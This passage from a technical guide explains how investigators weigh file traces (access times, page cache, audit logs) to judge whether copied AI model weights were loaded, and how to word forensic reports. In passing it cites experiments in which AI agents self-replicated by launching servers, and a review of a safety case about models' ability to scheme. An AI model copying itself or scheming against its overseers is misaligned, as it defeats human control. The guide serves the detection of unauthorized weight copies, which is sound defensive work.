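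How strongly a trace indicates a load depends mostly on how likely the trace is to appear without one. At an organisation where programs other than model servers seldom read copied weights, that probability might be 0.05 for a moved access time. The likelihood ratio would then be 20, and the same timestamp would raise the probability that the copy was loaded to 83%. An investigator who wants to use access times therefore has to find out what else reads files on that machine.

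The audit case is also sensitive to the probability of seeing the record without a load. If that probability were 0.1, the ratio would fall to 9 and the posterior probability to 69%. In the self-replication runs by Air and colleagues, 28 of the 77 servers that agents launched never answered, so failed launches are not rare. These runs don't give a better estimate than 0.01, but they are a reason not to assume that a server that opened the shards also loaded them.

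The probability of 1 in the first case is also doubtful, because it implies that an unmoved access time would rule out a load completely. The second argument rests on the same false premise. Suppose that 2% of loads leave no new access time, perhaps because of an unusual mount. An unmoved access time would then have a ratio of 0.02 / 0.05, or 0.4, and would lower the probability of a load from 20% to about 9%. So at this organisation an access time that has moved is almost worthless as evidence, but one that has not moved is moderately informative.

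Nobody has good data for these inputs. Schramp and Gruber (2026) reviewed thirteen works that apply likelihood ratios to traces from the operation of devices and systems. None covered operating-system traces, logs or caches, and none had been validated under casework conditions. An organisation could estimate one of the inputs itself by checking how often the access times of its unused copies have changed.

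Even without data, the calculation helps an investigator decide what to look for. Gruber proposes ranking traces by the logarithm of their ratio and setting aside those below a threshold. On a base-10 scale, the moved access time in the first case scores 0.02 and the audit record scores 1.95, so an investigator with only one hour should spend it on the audit log.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes similar difficulties in weighing evidence. It reviews a structured argument that certain models were unable to scheme (pursue hidden aims). Two reviewers compared how well the evidence fitted each claim and its negation. They found the process valuable because it forced them to look at the evidence from different angles, but they did not find the outputs directly useful. The likelihoods were "highly subjective", and the pieces of evidence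 overlapped.

### Traces with a common cause

One read can leave several file traces, so their likelihood ratios can't simply be multiplied as if the traces were independent. Suppose the machine restarted after the copying, and the investigator finds a moved access time, a fully cached copy and a series of inotify read events, each with a likelihood ratio of 20 on its own. Multiplying the ratios gives 8,000, which would raise the probability that the copy was loaded from 20% to more than 99.9%, even though a single checksum would leave all three traces.

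The correct calculation takes the traces in turn, and asks of each new one how probable it is given those already counted:

```
ratio for A and B = ratio for A × P(B if loaded, given A) / P(B if not loaded, given A)
```

Once the access time shows that a program read the files, cached pages are likely whether that program was a checksum tool or a server. The factors for the cached pages and the read events are therefore both close to 1. Together the three traces are only slightly stronger evidence than the access time alone, and the probability stays near 83%. For the same reason, 30 new access times from one pass through the shards count as one observation.

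Another trace strengthens the inference that a copy was loaded if it distinguishes loading from the other explanations. A process holding 150 GB of accelerator memory is such a trace, because a checksum tool would hold none. An access time that matches the audit record of a server opening a shard adds a little evidence, because it shows that the server then read or mapped the shard.

The UK Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, warns that treating related observations as independent risks "double-counting" and overstating their combined value. The same caution applies to the C-Scale, which examiners use to express the strength of digital evidence. Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger (2024) explain in *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction* that evidence ranks higher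 on this scale if several independent sources agree, particularly if those sources are hard to alter. AlBusaidi, Mat Kiah and Abdul Waha, in *Toward a unified methodology for preliminary digital evidence assessment*, combine the scale with the Bayesian updating described above.

An access time on the second machine and an inotify log on a separate log server can be independent records of the same read. If they agree, the investigator can be more confident that the read took place, but is no closer to knowing whether it was a checksum or a load.

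### What to collect first

The investigator's own work can change every trace discussed so far, so the order of collection matters. The most short-lived evidence comes first:

1. **Running processes.** The investigator saves the /proc files of every process that might have used the shards, along with its full command and its accelerator memory. A process can end at any moment and take this evidence with it.
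2. **The page cache.** Residency changes whenever programs need memory, so the investigator measures it next, as root. On kernels older than 6.5, fincore has to map the shards, so the timestamps have to come before this step.
3. **A memory image, if the case justifies one.** It should go straight to another machine. Writing a 256 GB image to the local disk through the page cache could push the shards out of memory.
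4. **Timestamps.** These last until the next recordable read. Saving them for 30 files takes about a second, so an investigator who is unsure of the kernel version loses almost nothing by doing it first.
5. **Logs and settings.** These include the audit log and rules, the server's own log, and the records of mount options, kernel version and clock.
6. **A disk image.** Reading the disk device directly does not go through the shards' inodes, so it leaves their access times alone. It can fill the page cache, which is one reason to do it late.
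7. **Checksums.** The investigator computes these from the image, mounted read-only.

File names and sizes are usually enough to identify the shards provisionally until the last step. Hashing the shards on the live machine at noon on Friday would replace their 30 access times of Monday 10:20 with Friday's, so the investigator could no longer show that no program had started to read the files between Tuesday and Friday. Hashing could also fill the cache with up to 140 GB of file contents and, if an audit rule covered the directory, would add 30 openings to the log.

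Gruber, Hargreaves and Freiling (2023) call this contamination, their term for any accidental transfer of features to relevant evidence at any stage of an investigation. Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger give the example of an examiner who means to start a computer from a separate forensic system but starts the computer's own system by mistake, which changes many timestamps. Some contamination is unavoidable on a live machine because even the collection commands start processes and use memory. If the investigator logs each command and its time, a later reader can separate the investigator's traces from earlier ones.

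Examiners need to see the timestamps at full precision, not just to the second. Thierry and Müller found that the copying function behind GNOME's file manager truncates access and modification times to whole microseconds, whereas ext4 stores nanoseconds. An access time whose nanosecond value ends in three zeros may therefore date from the copying, while one with other final digits is more likely to come from a later read.

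### Mount options, kernel version and clock

Every inference from an access time depends on the mount options and the kernel version, and a disk image may not show either with certainty. On a live machine, an investigator can save /proc/mounts, each candidate process's mountinfo file and the output of `uname -r` in a few seconds. These show only the current state, so the system log is worth checking for remounts and kernel updates since Monday.

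The investigator should compare the machine's clock with a reliable reference and note the difference, but this establishes only the clock's error at the time of the comparison. In *Was the clock correct?*, Vanini, Hargreaves and colleagues (2024) look for "time anchors", records that contain both the machine's own time and a time from a reliable outside source. An access time is not an anchor, because it comes from the machine's clock alone. Even anchors before and after an access don't prove that its timestamp is correct. The clock could be right at the first anchor, at 10:00, and later be five hours behind, so that a file access at 15:02 gets a timestamp of 10:02 and appears to follow the anchor by a couple of minutes. The log of the time-synchronisation service may show whether the clock jumped.

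A constant clock error matters less when comparing timestamps from the same machine. If the second machine's clock was always five minutes slow, a shard's access and change times are both five minutes early, but their order is still right. Timestamps from two machines are harder to compare. According to Heinzl and Nissl, they establish an order only if they differ by more than the sum of the possible clock errors. Suppose a log on the first machine dates the end of the copying to 10:00:05, and a shard on the second has an access time of 10:00:25. If the clocks may be wrong by 10 and 15 seconds, the 20-second gap is too small to show which came first. Errors of this size are realistic. In a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers, cited by Heinzl and Nissl, only about 74% were within 10 seconds of a reference clock.

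Strange values may have ordinary explanations. For example, Vanini, Gruber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding strategies and challenges of timestamp tampering* that a timestamp of 1 January 1970 can be one that software never initialised.

### Wording a report

The Forensic Science Regulator's guidance applies to criminal cases in England and Wales, but much of it suits any investigation of copied weights. It treats source, activity and offence as separate levels of question. A checksum can answer the source question, whether the files match the developer's model. Access traces bear on the activity question, whether a program loaded the files. A court decides whether anyone committed an offence.

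Under the guidance, experts addressing questions about activity compare two mutually exclusive propositions, such as "a server loaded the weights from this copy" and "a program read the copy only to compute a checksum". The expert reports how much more probable the observations are under one proposition than under the other, not how probable the propositions themselves are. In the audit example, the record is 90 times as probable if a program loaded the copy, but the prior odds that one did were 1 to 4, so the updated odds are 22.5 to 1. Confusing the two is known as the transposed conditional, or the prosecutor's fallacy.

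A court sets its own prior odds, so an expert's report to a court should not include the 96% figure. A company deciding whether to treat its model as in use elsewhere needs a figure like that, or at least a rough judgement. An internal report can give one if it also states the prior odds and the reasons for them.

The guidance offers a verbal scale:

| Likelihood ratio | Wording for the observations |
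|---|---|
| About 1 to 3 | No more probable under A than under B, so they do not assist |
| About 3 to 10 | Slightly more probable |
| About 10 to 100 | More probable |
| About 100 to 1,000 | Much more probable |
| About 1,000 to 10,000 | Very much more probable |

At the organisation that hashes every copy, the changed access time has a ratio of 1.05 and would "not assist". The audit record has a ratio of 90 and would be "more probable" if a program had loaded the copy. These two placements are only illustrations because the inputs are invented. If the probabilities rest on experience alone, the Forensic Science Regulator wants the expert to choose a verbal expression, say that it rests on experience, and give no number. Readers should not convert the expression back into a number either.

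The statement "the access times are consistent with a load" is true in the running example, but the times are equally consistent with a checksum. The guidance warns against "consistent with" when an expert has only one proposition to consider, because the findings may fit others as well. It also distinguishes "I found none" from "none was present". An investigator can report as fact that the audit log contains no opening of the shards, but can only infer that no program opened them, and that inference depends on the rule having been active and the log being complete.

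A report also has to state its assumptions about the integrity of the records, because anyone with enough access to the machine could have altered some of them. Security research often leaves these assumptions vague. In 28 of the 38 detector papers that Heinzl and Nissl audited, the researchers trusted the evidence or treated its manipulation as out of scope, and none stated which conclusions would still hold if records were missing or false.

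### The same load in three states of evidence

Suppose someone copies the shards at 10:00 on Monday, an administrator hashes them at 10:20, and an inference server loads them at 11:00. The server maps the shards, moves the weights to its graphics processors and removes the mappings. No program reads the files again. The second machine has 256 GB of memory, an ext4 filesystem with relatime and no audit rules. When an investigator receives the case at noon on Friday, all 30 access times are about 10:20 on Monday, whatever other traces have survived.

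#### The server is still running

The server has no shards open or mapped, and its `read_bytes` counter is low because the copying left the weights in the page cache. Its command line names /srv/copy, it started just before 11:00 on Monday, and it holds 150 GB of accelerator memory. The investigator searches for other files of the same sizes and finds none. After saving this evidence, the investigator sends the server a short question and gets an answer.

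The remaining alternative is that the server loaded its weights from somewhere else, such as network storage or a directory that someone has since deleted. That would be odd, given the command line, but file records can't exclude it. The report could say:

> At noon on Friday, a server whose command line named /srv/copy was answering requests. In my opinion, based on experience, my observations are much more probable if the server loaded the weights from /srv/copy than if it loaded them from another source.

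This opinion is not based on the timestamps. An investigator who relied on them might have concluded that no program had used the files since the checksum was computed.

#### The machine has rebooted

The machine restarted at 03:00 on Wednesday, and nobody started the server again. On Friday there is no process to examine, and none of the copy is in the page cache. The investigator can still confirm that the filesystem uses relatime, and the system log shows no remount other than the restart.

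The access times then exclude new reads and new mappings after 10:20 on Tuesday, and the restart ended any mapping made before that. The period from Monday's checksum to the restart remains open. A load at 11:00 on Monday would have left exactly these traces, and so would no load at all, so the likelihood ratio for a load in that period is about 1. The strongest defensible statement is:

> A program read or mapped each shard at about 10:20 on Monday. If relatime was in effect throughout, no program read the shards after the restart at 03:00 on Wednesday. My observations do not help determine whether a program loaded the weights before the restart.

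The server's own log might settle the matter if it was on the disk, since many servers record the model they load.

#### Only a disk image is available

This time the machine ran until Friday, when its owner shut it down normally and supplied an image of the disk. The evidence that decided the first scenario is gone. /etc/fstab lists only "defaults", which suggests relatime but doesn't prove it was in effect. Nobody compared the clock with a reference before the shutdown.

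The image still supports one conclusion about the mount. Each access time is about 20 minutes later than the shard's change time. A program that explicitly set the access time would have moved the change time as well, so the later value almost certainly comes from the kernel recording a read or a mapping. The filesystem was therefore not under noatime at 10:20 on Monday, at least on the mount that the program used. Someone could have changed the options later. The report could say:

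> The stored access times show that a program read or mapped each shard at about 10:20 on Monday by the machine's clock, whose accuracy I could not check. If access-time updates stayed on for every mount, no program made a new read request or mapping after 10:20 on Tuesday. I cannot tell whether a program loaded the weights.

The second sentence leaves room for a program that mapped the shards on Monday and went on reading them until the shutdown.

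An audit rule on /srv/copy, in place before Monday, would have improved both of the weaker reports, because the audit log is on the disk and survives a restart. If it showed the server opening all 30 shards at 11:00 on Monday, either report could add:

> The audit log records an inference server opening all 30 shards at 11:00 on Monday. From experience, I think this entry is more probable if the server loaded the weights than if no program did.
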